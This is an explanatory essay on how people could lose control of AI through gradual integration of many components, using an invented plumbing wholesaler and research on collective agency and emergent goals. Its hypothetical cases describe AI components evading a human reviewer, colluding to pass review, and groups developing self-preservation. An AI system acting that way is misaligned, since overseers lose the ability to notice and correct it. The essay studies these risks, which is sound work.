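# Loss of control through the gradual integration of many AI components

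## The concern and the concepts it needs

Loss of control through gradual integration is a hypothesis about how people could lose the ability to direct the AI systems they use. A company or public agency buys an AI tool, later buys another, and connects the two to save work. After a few years, much of the organisation's business runs through a system that nobody designed as a whole. The worry is that such a system could come to pursue an outcome that nobody chose and that none of its parts pursues, and that the people nominally in charge would by then be unable to notice, or unable to do much about it. Most writing on losing control of AI instead considers a single, very capable model that escapes its developers or resists them.

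The concern combines two claims, one about a system's goals and one about whether people can correct it, and either could hold without the other. A system might have a strange goal but be only a nuisance because someone can easily switch it off. It might also be impossible to correct despite having no goal at all, if the organisation cannot function without it.

The components for such systems are already common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a sharp rise during 2025 in the deployment of AI that acts on its own. This research agenda has more than 100 contributors, with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers. It lists the stability of systems with many such components among ten principles for managing the risk, and it describes practices for multi-agent systems as among the less mature and still being researched.

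### A firm that adds one tool at a time

The example of Orrin Supply, an invented wholesaler of plumbing parts, illustrates the process but does not prove anything about it.

In its first year with AI, Orrin buys a demand forecaster, which predicts how many of each part customers will order next month. Staff read the forecasts and still do the buying themselves. Some months later the firm adds a pricing tool that turns the forecasts into proposed prices, and the sales manager approves each list. In the second year it adds a purchasing agent, which orders from suppliers and settles delivery dates by email, within a budget. At first the purchasing manager signs off every order. She finds that she approves nearly all of them, the volume grows, and Orrin installs an automated reviewer that checks orders and price changes against company policy and sends her only the doubtful ones. In the third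 year the firm adds an orchestrator with a shared memory. The operations director now types one instruction a week, such as "keep shortages under two per cent and protect the margin", and the orchestrator divides the work among the other four. All of them read and write notes in the shared memory about suppliers, past decisions and the reviewer's reasons for rejections.

Each purchase paid for itself. At no meeting did anyone decide to hand Orrin's buying and pricing to a machine.

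A *component* is one AI model, tool or agent that does a limited job inside a larger system. Orrin has five components, plus a memory that they share. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective. The purchasing agent fits this definition, but the forecaster doesn't, because it only returns a table of numbers. The purchasing agent consists of a language model, which is a program that reads and produces text, and a *scaffold*, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes an action, the scaffold executes it and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished.

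An *orchestrator* is the program or model that splits a task, assigns the pieces to components and combines the results. Not every system has one. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts systems of language-model agents into three kinds. In centralised systems, a core agent acts as a "central planner". In decentralised systems, agents interact as equals and group behaviour arises from their exchanges. Hybrid systems combine the two. Orrin's system is a hybrid because the orchestrator plans, but the components also react to one another's notes without going through it.

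So the orchestrator may not be what steers the system. The *controlling layer* is whatever part or pattern of a system steers what the other components do, whether or not anyone designed it to. At Orrin the orchestrator is the obvious candidate. The reviewer is another. If every component shapes its proposals to what the reviewer approves, then the reviewer's approvals steer what the firm buys, although its job was only to check the proposals. The notes in the shared memory are a third candidate, even though nobody wrote them as instructions.

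The last term, *goal-directed*, is the hardest to define. A system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it pursues an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. It need not have feelings or an inner life. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes a similar standard called functional agency, which requires that a system take actions towards a goal, model their outcomes, and change its behaviour when the link between action and outcome changes. Both definitions depend mainly on adjustment. If Orrin's main supplier of valves closes and the purchasing agent finds another, that counts as evidence of a goal. Water running downhill also ends up somewhere predictable, but it would not start moving uphill to reach the same place if the valley floor rose.

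The same paper holds that interactions within a whole can give it a high degree of functional agency, even when the individual agents are much simpler. It adds that such capabilities are not automatic, because somebody has to design or facilitate the properties they rely on. This weakens the idea that integration alone produces agency, but does not rule it out, since people can facilitate something without meaning to. A plausible example is a firm that installs a shared memory for convenience.

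### What it takes to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long treatments of losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who buys a ticket in a fair lottery doesn't control the draw, because winning is possible but not reliable. They call whoever sets the goal the *entity* and whatever the entity uses to reach it the *system*. The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of the method by which a class learns. At Orrin, the entity is the owners and managers, and the system is the warehouse, the staff and the five components.

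Being in control then has four requirements, and Orrin shows how each can wear thin.

The entity must be able to set goals and reset them as circumstances change. Orrin's director still types the weekly instruction, but if the components have settled into routines that a new instruction barely alters, the director has little power to reset the goals.

The system must also contain a working *control loop*, which repeats sensing, decision-making and intervention for as long as the goal stands. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. In the first year Orrin's sales manager ran such a loop herself, since she reviewed every price. By the third year her information about the system comes from a weekly summary that the system's own orchestrator compiles.

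The principle of *requisite variety*, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956, says that a regulator must have enough different responses to match the different disturbances it has to counteract. A heater that copes with a mild winter fails in a blizzard, and so does a strong heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do, its intrinsic variety, from what it *will* do in operation, its effective variety, and only the latter counts. Orrin's purchasing manager can in principle cancel any order, but hundreds come through each day and she works alone, so she cancels almost none. She can also shut everything down, but that is a single, expensive response to many possible problems.

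Finally, the goals of the parts must align sufficiently with those of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose drivers have aims of their own. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver wants to learn the guitar and practises after work, but it does matter if he wants to finish early by skipping the far end of the route. They point out that a part with more discretion can cope with more surprises but also has more room to act against the goals of the whole. Orrin faces this trade-off each time it raises the purchasing agent's budget.

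On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on the entity and the goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f(g, s)*, which equals "yes" when the system *s* gives the entity a reliable way of reaching a plausible goal *g*. An entity can have control with respect to one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. Orrin's owners might keep control of the firm's profits while losing control of which suppliers it deals with and on what terms. This matters for gradual integration because profits, which owners watch most closely, could look healthy throughout while the owners lose control of other parts of the business.

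It also follows that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by fabricated evidence lose some of their ability to judge cases, but no AI gains that ability. I think this is the most useful idea in the paper and also the source of its main weakness.

The idea is useful but broad. Under it, a broken boiler counts as loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also borrows a distinction from the *International AI Safety Report*. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or trust. In active loss of control, AI systems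 behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight.

Gradual integration can involve both passive and active loss of control. The delegation at Orrin is passive because it happens through a series of reasonable decisions. So far it resembles *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces the human work on which institutions depend. But if the connected system began to adjust in ways that kept people from correcting it, the loss of control would look active, even though no component had aimed to defy anyone. To cover both forms, *loss of control* can be defined as the state in which people can no longer set a system's goals, or can no longer notice and correct its departures from them.

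### Three cases that look alike from outside

Suppose Orrin's managers discover that the firm's buying has drifted somewhere they never intended. At least three quite different things could be going on.

One component may have taken over. Perhaps the model inside the orchestrator acquired its own goal in training and now uses its position to route work around the reviewer. This is the familiar case of a misaligned AI, and integration matters mainly because it lets one bad component affect more of the system. Inspecting that model could in principle reveal the problem, and replacing it would remove the source.

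Many components may instead share a goal and cooperate. Suppose Orrin built its purchasing agent, reviewer and orchestrator on the same underlying model, and that model has a learned bias towards getting tasks marked as complete. The purchasing agent words its orders so that they pass review, and the reviewer passes them because it has the same bias. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word collusion for a related problem, unwanted cooperation between agents in settings such as markets, where people need them to compete. Because all of Orrin's components share the goal, replacing one would achieve little, but inspecting any one might be enough to find the problem.

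The remaining possibility is that the whole pursues a goal that no component has, a *system-level goal*. Imagine that the orchestrator reuses plans that finished on time, and that the shared memory records which orders went through without a person querying them. Over some months, the purchasing agent's orders get smaller, because small orders seldom reach the purchasing manager. Suppliers with tidy paperwork replace cheaper ones. To examine orders more closely, the managers lower the value at which the reviewer must refer an order to a human, and the orders shrink again. An outside observer would now predict the system's next move better by assuming that it aims to keep people out of the process than by reading its instructions. Yet no component has this aim, since the purchasing agent only places orders, the reviewer only applies a policy, and the memory only stores notes.

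A sceptic can fairly reply that this goal is located in the orchestrator and its notes, so the example is really a component takeover. That depends on how the orchestrator behaves on its own. If the same orchestrator still steered work away from people in another firm, starting with an empty memory, the goal would belong to the component; otherwise, it would belong to the arrangement. Real cases could fall anywhere between.

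The system-level goal is the central question because ordinary testing is least likely to catch it. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Good tests of every component at Orrin could rule out a rogue orchestrator or a bias that all the components share, but they would be much weaker evidence about what the five do together. Researchers have begun to treat that as a problem in its own right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) is about when a group of language-model agents acts like a *collective agent*, meaning a group whose joint behaviour can be predicted well by treating it as a single goal-directed agent. It offers conditions under which this can be ruled out.

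Orrin's managers can lose just as much control in the other two cases, where one component takes over or the components share a goal. They can also lose as much when there is no goal at all and the five components interact in ways nobody can follow.

### From metasystems to emergent agency

The idea that separate systems can come under a new level of control is much older than language models. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, built a theory of evolution around it in *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977). He worked in the tradition of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. His central concept was the *metasystem transition*, the step from a system to a larger one that contains a set of such systems "organized and controlled in a definite manner".

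Joslyn's (1986) review of Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* quotes the fuller account. At any stage a system has a "highest controlling device", the subsystem that arose most recently and has the highest level of organisation. The next stage comes when such systems multiply and join into a single whole, and trial and error produces a control system over them with a new subsystem at its head. Turchin read the history of life as a series of these steps, in which simple reflexes control movement, learning controls reflexes, thinking controls learning, and culture controls thinking.

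Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, a later summary by Turchin and Joslyn, adds details relevant to AI. The new control need not have a separate organ, at least to begin with. When cells first clumped into multicellular bodies, the control mechanism amounted to "just holding cells together". This is one reason to define a controlling layer as a part *or pattern*. A controller also need not be made of anything special. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Integration and differentiation* gives the example of nervous systems, which consist of specialised cells of basically the same kind as the rest, and notes that specialisation typically follows once the parts have come under common control.

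Size doesn't indicate importance either. In *From Step to Step*, the book's fifth chapter, Turchin says transitions can happen "in the provinces", deep inside a larger system, where they change the whole only slightly. Adding an orchestrator to Orrin's buying department would be one such transition. He also treats automation and computers as a new level of control over engines, which gives production "the character of an autonomous, self-controlling system".

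In the later summary, Turchin and Joslyn leave the person at the keyboard out of their list of the levels of control in a computer, reasoning that the hierarchy "always has the human user on the top". That was a safe assumption for the machines they had in mind, but the dispute here is over whether it holds for a firm like Orrin in its third year.

Joslyn, an admirer, lists several limits of the concept. Turchin does not develop it with much rigour, makes no use of information theory, and writes of "Nature" as though it had tasks to perform. The top of his hierarchy is also doubtful, since minds and culture probably arose together and not one after the other. The bigger problem for this report is that the concept is so broad. Turchin and Joslyn count the program that translates Fortran, an early programming language, into machine instructions as a metasystem transition, although Fortran compilers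 have not caused anyone to lose control. Turchin's definition requires only a new level of control, not one whose goal conflicts with its users' goals.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues addressed the missing half in a report on the risks of many advanced AI agents interacting. Section 3.6 covers what they call emergent agency. They call a behaviour emergent when a whole exhibits it and none of its parts does when viewed individually. Accumulation alone does not count, so a thousand agents that each send one email do not show emergent behaviour by sending a thousand in total.

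They then distinguish *emergent capabilities*, which are things the group can do but its members cannot, from *emergent goals*, which are objectives that help predict the group's behaviour but not that of its members. Termites are an example of both. A single termite might be unable to build a mound, while the colony does it well. It would also be unreasonable to treat one termite as having the goal of building a mound, although that goal could predict the colony's behaviour very well.

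The distinction matters because a capability can emerge from a group of AI systems while a person still directs them. Hammond and colleagues describe narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals. If these systems were joined in a loop of testing and revising, they could design dangerous compounds far beyond the abilities of any one of them, and a person could be directing them the entire time. Hammond and colleagues connect this to Eric Drexler's view of AI as a collection of specialised services. The later "patchwork" hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents, is likewise mainly about capability.

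Hammond and colleagues illustrate emergent goals with a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot has instructions to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together the bots could subtly but systematically shift users' political views, though no bot has that aim. Here Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe goals to a system only when doing so helps to predict it. By that standard their example is incomplete, because a steady political drift might be only a side effect. Before calling it a goal, one would want to see the bots' joint behaviour compensate for obstacles, for instance by producing the same drift through different content after the network changed its rules.

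They also suggest that agents that come to rely on one another, for example within a firm, could develop self-preservation as a sub-goal of the group, even if no single agent showed it.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence. They call discussion of emergence among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative", and a footnote says their section on it is the only one on a risk without a case study. The best demonstration they could cite was a swarm of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination. They knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those running on language models, or of collective agency that posed an obvious risk. The closest candidate since then is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) interprets it as a case of goals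 shifting within a collective, but still finds "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

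## How a system can have a goal that none of its parts has

Suppose Orrin Supply replaces its automated reviewer with three checkers from three vendors. An order now has to meet three conditions: the price is fair, the supplier is reliable, and the warehouse needs the stock. Each checker judges each condition, a small program takes the majority answer, and the order goes out if all three conditions pass. One morning the checkers answer like this about an order for brass fittings:

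| | Fair price? | Reliable supplier? | Stock needed? | Would approve alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Checker B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Checker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the system approves an order that every checker would have refused. The approval comes from how the program combines the answers, not from a malfunction. If Orrin's programmer had asked each checker for one overall verdict and counted those, the same opinions would have produced a unanimous refusal. Someone who tested each checker separately on this order would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

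Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat it as an instance of an impossibility theorem they had published two years earlier. The theorem shows that no procedure for combining judgments on connected questions can always give consistent results while meeting a few minimal requirements. Roughly, the procedure must accept whatever consistent opinions the members hold, count the members equally, and treat every question in the same way. A group that has to be consistent must therefore drop at least one of these requirements. Orrin gave up equal treatment of the questions, because votes on the conditions settle the verdict and nobody counts votes on the verdict itself. As a result, the group's verdict can differ from that of every member.

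This is a group judgment, but it isn't yet a goal. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List requires three things of an intentional agent: states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. A person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. The approval of the brass fittings functions somewhat like a belief, but nothing in the arrangement functions like a desire. If approved orders stopped arriving at the warehouse, the checkers would keep voting as before.

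List thinks some organised groups do meet all three conditions. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and students of international relations do the same with states. He argues that if we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them, much as the usefulness of electromagnetic fields in physics is a reason to believe they exist. The argument doesn't cover every collection of people. Workers on strike cooperate, but the agents are still the individual workers. A group can be an agent even when its members disagree bitterly about its direction, but it does need structure. *Collective Wisdom* mentions voting procedures and deliberation protocols as ways for a group to form judgments, and contrasts groups that have them with a random crowd of pedestrians.

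*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies this account to AI. It suggests that a fully automated corporation could have beliefs and motivations different from those of its member agents, and that such groups might arise from a market in AI services without anyone designing them. It gives no example of such a group, and it leaves open how much, if anything, copies of a single language model gain from forming a collective.

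### An actor and a critic

A very common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, shows how a combination of parts can acquire a goal. The design consists of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the simplest version, with a single decision. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's score is −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the reward received and *Y* is the prediction, so the critic does best when its predictions are accurate.

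This design could choose routes for Orrin's delivery van, with a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. The van arrives on time 90% of the time on a clear road and 20% of the time in traffic. The motorway is clear on 80% of days and the back road on 30%. A well-trained critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the motorway and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for the back road, so the actor chooses the motorway. Then roadworks reverse the two roads' chances of being clear. Once the critic has learned the new pattern, its predictions swap and the actor chooses the back road.

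The pair behaves as though it aims at punctual deliveries, yet neither part is maximising them. The critic would get a perfect score for correctly predicting that every delivery will be late. If the critic greatly overestimated the chance of a punctual delivery by the slower road, the actor would send the van that way and still score highly. If someone held the critic's predictions fixed while the roads changed, the actor wouldn't change its choice. The pair is goal-directed because the critic adjusts its predictions when the roads change and the actor adjusts its choices in response.

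This caused trouble for a method of safety analysis in which researchers diagram the variables in an AI system and use the arrows to work out which parts of the world the system has an incentive to influence. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the method because one seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system, with the critic as its only agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, though in practice it clearly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram should contain two agents, and that a coarser diagram with one combined agent is also accurate and shows the missing incentive.

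The actor-critic design shows that a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. However, it is a poor example of a goal that nobody chose, because engineers pick the reward and build the actor and critic to maximise it together.

Recommendation systems, which Kenton and colleagues also discuss, are a closer example. A system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to prevent this by having the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. This can fail if engineers fit the user model to past click data, as is common. A change in how people respond to recommendations then changes the model, which changes what the system recommends. The whole system would then adapt to the way its content alters opinions, which is the influence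 the proposal was supposed to remove. This conclusion comes from analysing a diagram rather than observing a deployed system, but it shows how a connection that looks harmless can give a system a goal.

### When several agents count as one

Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for why the one-agent diagram is accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond give one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, which defines a collective agent in three steps.

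The theory defines an agent by rational response. Its models have two layers of variables. One layer holds what happens on a particular occasion, such as the route, the traffic and the arrival time. The other holds the *mechanisms*, the rules that produce those events, such as the actor's policy for choosing routes or the chances of traffic on each road. A mechanism can depend on other mechanisms, as when the policy changes because the chances of traffic have changed. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome. In the main version of the theory, a policy is rational if no other policy would yield higher expected utility while all the other mechanisms stay the same. A mechanism responds rationally to a utility function, and so counts as an agent with respect to it, if it produces a rational policy for every setting of the other mechanisms, including settings that have never occurred.

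The test is too easy to pass. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy maximises it, so even a doorstop would count as an agent. This description fits any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts, given the same immediate inputs.

The last step is to define when a simple model faithfully represents a detailed one. Suppose the detailed model of a firm describes every component, and the simple model has a single decision-maker called "the buying department". A translation between them covers both events and changes to the mechanisms. The simple model is faithful if making a change in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change and working out its result in the simple model. In symbols,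 *P*(τ(*V*) after *y*) = *P*(*V*\* after ω(*y*)), where *V* stands for the detailed events, *V*\* for the simple ones and *y* for the change, while τ translates events and ω translates changes. This must hold for every change that ω covers and when nothing is changed. A stronger version also requires that every possible change to the simple model's mechanisms correspond to some change to the detailed model.

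A group is a collective agent if a faithful simple model represents it as a single agent. For the delivery van, the simple model drops the critic and keeps the route, the traffic and the arrival. Its decision rule picks the route with the higher chance of punctual arrival. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model gives the same choices as the detailed one for every possible setting of the traffic and reward probabilities, and that the combined agent maximises reward. The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right, which they aren't during training or just after the roadworks begin. They acknowledge that their models describe the end point of learning, not the process that leads to it.

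Components with the same goal don't automatically form one agent under this definition. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and both get nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so modeling them as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The prediction is right if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Kenton and colleagues' own algorithm wrongly merges agents that share a utility function, an error they hoped to fix. In Orrin's case, a bias common to the purchasing agent and the reviewer would be a reason for concern, but it wouldn't be enough to make the two a collective agent, because that also depends on how each anticipates the other.

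### What the mathematics can rule out

Most of this machinery identifies collective agents. Proposition 16 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does the reverse and gives conditions under which a group is not one. It starts from a simple model that is faithful in the stronger sense, and picks out one candidate agent in it. The candidate is not a non-trivial agent if both of these conditions hold:

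1. The translation of the candidate's inputs loses no information, so that different inputs in the detailed model always remain different in the simple one.
2. Every component mechanism that makes up the candidate is *independent*, meaning that it stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If no component changes its rule of behaviour when the world starts to work differently, and the summary doesn't blur what the components receive, then the group can't change its rule either. Any two contexts in the simple model each result from some change to the detailed model, and the components follow the same rules under both changes. Because the summary doesn't blur what they receive, the group's rule is also the same in both contexts. A non-trivial agent needs two contexts in which its rule differs, so the group can't be one.

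The result would be false without the condition about inputs. Suppose a checker at Orrin always approves suppliers with tidy paperwork and always refuses the rest, while the simple model records only that an order is for valves. If a trade fair brings in many new suppliers with tidy paperwork, the checker will approve a larger share of valve orders. In the simple model, this looks like a change in the checker's policy, even though the checker is still following the same rule.

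A system of language models may not meet these conditions, because a deployed model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay the same while people use it. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, since it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They count its training process as an agent, because retraining in the altered world would have produced a different policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. If the heater starts to cool the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. By this reasoning, a set of frozen models at Orrin would have independent mechanisms, which is half of what is needed to rule out a collective agent.

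This reasoning doesn't hold for components that can read about their situation. When Orrin's main valve supplier closes, the purchasing agent reads an email about it and orders elsewhere, without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues note that people clearly count as agents partly because one can tell them in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. One can tell a language model this too.

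How this affects Proposition 16 depends on where we draw the line between a component's inputs and its mechanism. If the email, the prompt and the notes in shared memory all count as inputs, the rule that turns text into action stays fixed, so the condition on mechanisms holds. But the condition on inputs then requires the simple model to distinguish between any two different texts that the components could receive, and such a model would hardly be simple. A model that managers could use would have variables such as the size of orders and the share of orders that reach a person. It fails the condition on inputs because it gives many different notes the same value.

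The line could also be drawn elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse placed repeatedly in the same small maze. Its mechanism is the habit it settles into, which can change when the cheese moves. On that reading, the purchasing agent's mechanism is the way it buys once its memory has filled up. A stricter reviewer fills that memory with different rejections, which changes how the agent buys, so the condition on mechanisms fails.

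The proposition gives Orrin no guarantee on either reading. This doesn't show that Orrin's system has a goal, since a group can fail the conditions and still be nothing like an agent. The result applies better to narrower arrangements, such as a chain of frozen models that starts every job with an empty memory and whose inputs the simple model records in full. Even there, meeting the conditions means less than it seems to. If every text counts as an input, a frozen model that reads that a supplier has closed and finds another one doesn't count as an agent either, although for a manager's purposes it is certainly pursuing a supply of valves.

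Jørgensen and colleagues propose using such results to check safety schemes in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, since these schemes would fail if the systems had a hidden common goal. They present the proposition as only a first example of its kind and leave a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges to future work.

### A thousand voters in five countries

The same paper includes a simulation that shows how much depends on the way a group combines its members' preferences. Five countries, with 99 to 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total, vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is their own country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all five, and the coefficients *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from some domestic pollution, with diminishing returns, but suffer from the total.

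Jørgensen and colleagues then change what citizens want, as a tax or a campaign might, by lowering *a* by different amounts for different people. The detailed model computes the result from all 1,000 citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They train a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then test it on 500 new ones. Their baseline ignores the changes and always predicts the original level of pollution, or the average level where chance plays a part.

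The paper considers three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, and the country picks the level with the greatest total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the middle vote. Under random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Change in error |
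|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first of these results was bound to be good, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The countries really are agents with such utilities, so the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, because a country run by its middle voter behaves very nearly like a single maximiser, which nothing guaranteed in advance. Under random dictator, the outcome depends on a draw that no model of preferences could predict, which explains the large errors in both columns. The country takes on the goal of whichever citizen is drawn, so it has no stable goal of its own.

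The citizens come from the same population in all three cases, so studying individual citizens would not explain why countries act as agents under one rule and not under another. That supports the main claim of this line of research, that a group's agency can depend on how its members are connected. It gives much weaker support to the more worrying claim that a group can acquire a strange new goal, because a country under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting wants the sum of what its citizens want. The simulation also contains no AI systems, and the paper describes it as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism.

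### Whether a goal is only a manner of speaking

A sceptic might accept the mathematics and still find talk of goals empty, because almost anything can be described as having a goal. One could say that a rock that happens to fit a drainpipe has the goal of stopping the water. If a system-level goal is only a description like this, Orrin's managers have no real goal to look for and only ordinary software faults to worry about.

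The usual reply, which List takes from Dennett, is that only some of these descriptions predict behaviour. Kenton and colleagues sharpen this test by asking what would happen if the world were different. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at what each actually does might call both optimal, and Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier formal definition of agency on this ground. Descriptions in terms of goals can also fail, as the random-dictator result shows, because treating those countries as agents gave worse predictions than ignoring the changes to their citizens' preferences.

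This reply is mostly right, but the formal definition of non-trivial agency isn't enough to support it. The definition requires behaviour to maximise a utility function and to vary between contexts, but it doesn't require the utility function to explain the variation. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so any mechanism whose behaviour varies between contexts meets the definition. A sluice gate that opens wider in heavier rain would count as a non-trivial agent, even though it has no preferences. The definition excludes rocks, but to exclude the sluice gate it would also have to require the utility function to predict *which way* the behaviour will change in new cases. The voting simulation tests this with 500 new examples.

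Predicting a system's behaviour well doesn't settle which goal it has because, as Jørgensen and colleagues note, behaviour doesn't generally determine a unique utility function. Orrin's shrinking orders fit both a goal of keeping people out of the process and a goal of finishing orders quickly, since people are slow. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only if someone changed the circumstances, for example by hiring enough staff to make human approval faster than automated approval. Until then, a manager could use either description, although the first sounds much more sinister.

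The choice of description can matter even when all the facts are known. *A Phylogeny of Agents* considers a fully automated AI firm that can be described as a market, as a system that predicts its own inputs, or as a black box maximising a utility function. It argues that the firm can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues accept that whether their method labels something a decision, a utility or neither depends on which variables the analyst included, and that a coarser choice of variables may reveal an agent or hide one.

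Goals are still not arbitrary, because once someone has chosen the variables, the predictions are right or wrong. A few of these predictions matter much more than the rest for keeping control of a system. Orrin's managers, for example, need to know whether the orders will shrink again if they lower the referral threshold again. Someone who is sceptical about goals can predict this as well as anyone else. Researchers are starting to develop practical measures of such group-level behaviour, including the information-theoretic measures in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025).

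### Agents made of agents

Some researchers think the deeper problem is that there is no adequate theory of how agents combine. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an introduction written as an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit calls this a critical gap in AI safety. He observes that many agents consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments and states consist of citizens. He calls the whole a *superagent* and its members *subagents*, and like List he uses Dennett's test to decide whether a collection counts as a superagent.

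Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that meets three requirements. First, the whole and its parts must be objects of the same type, so that the theory can be applied again at the next level up. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Second, the theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and cases in which a superagent's gain in agency reduces that of its subagents. Third, its objects must represent something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. His example is a corporation that adopts employee loyalty as an instrumental goal because it would benefit from more loyal employees.

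That example is the part of his case most relevant to gradual integration. A system-level goal at Orrin could concern the components and the staff as well as valves and margins. If plans run more smoothly when the reviewer asks few questions, a system that adjusts to make plans run smoothly will tend to end up with such a reviewer. A theory with one level can describe the reviewer's behaviour and the system's, but it can't easily describe how one influences the other.

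Kulveit compares the present situation with the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moral philosophers each knew something about conflict and cooperation, but few people suspected that a single branch of mathematics could cover all of it. The comparison is more a hope than an argument, since many scattered subjects have never been unified in this way. One reader of the post worries that people in the field rely too heavily on formal approaches, because economists and psychologists mostly understand complex systems by combining many partial tools. Another reader would prefer the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because a theory can be hierarchical without applying at every scale, for example if it has three layers that each work differently.

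The causal theory of collective agency does quite well on the first of Kulveit's requirements, because it treats a collective as an agent in the same sense as its members. The theory includes utility functions but little about beliefs, and it doesn't cover conflict between a collective and its parts.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) is mainly about conflict of this kind. It studies the parts of a single neural network, not a group of separate AI systems, and represents each part as a probability distribution over outcomes. A high probability means that the part both expects the outcome and favours it. The value of an outcome *o* to part *i* is the logarithm of its probability, log *P*ᵢ(*o*), because training a language model amounts to maximising the average of such logarithms over its training text.

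The paper combines the parts by *logarithmic pooling*, which raises each part's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the part's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales these products so that they add up to one across outcomes. *Linear pooling*, by contrast, takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A part gains from joining if its expected log-probability is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

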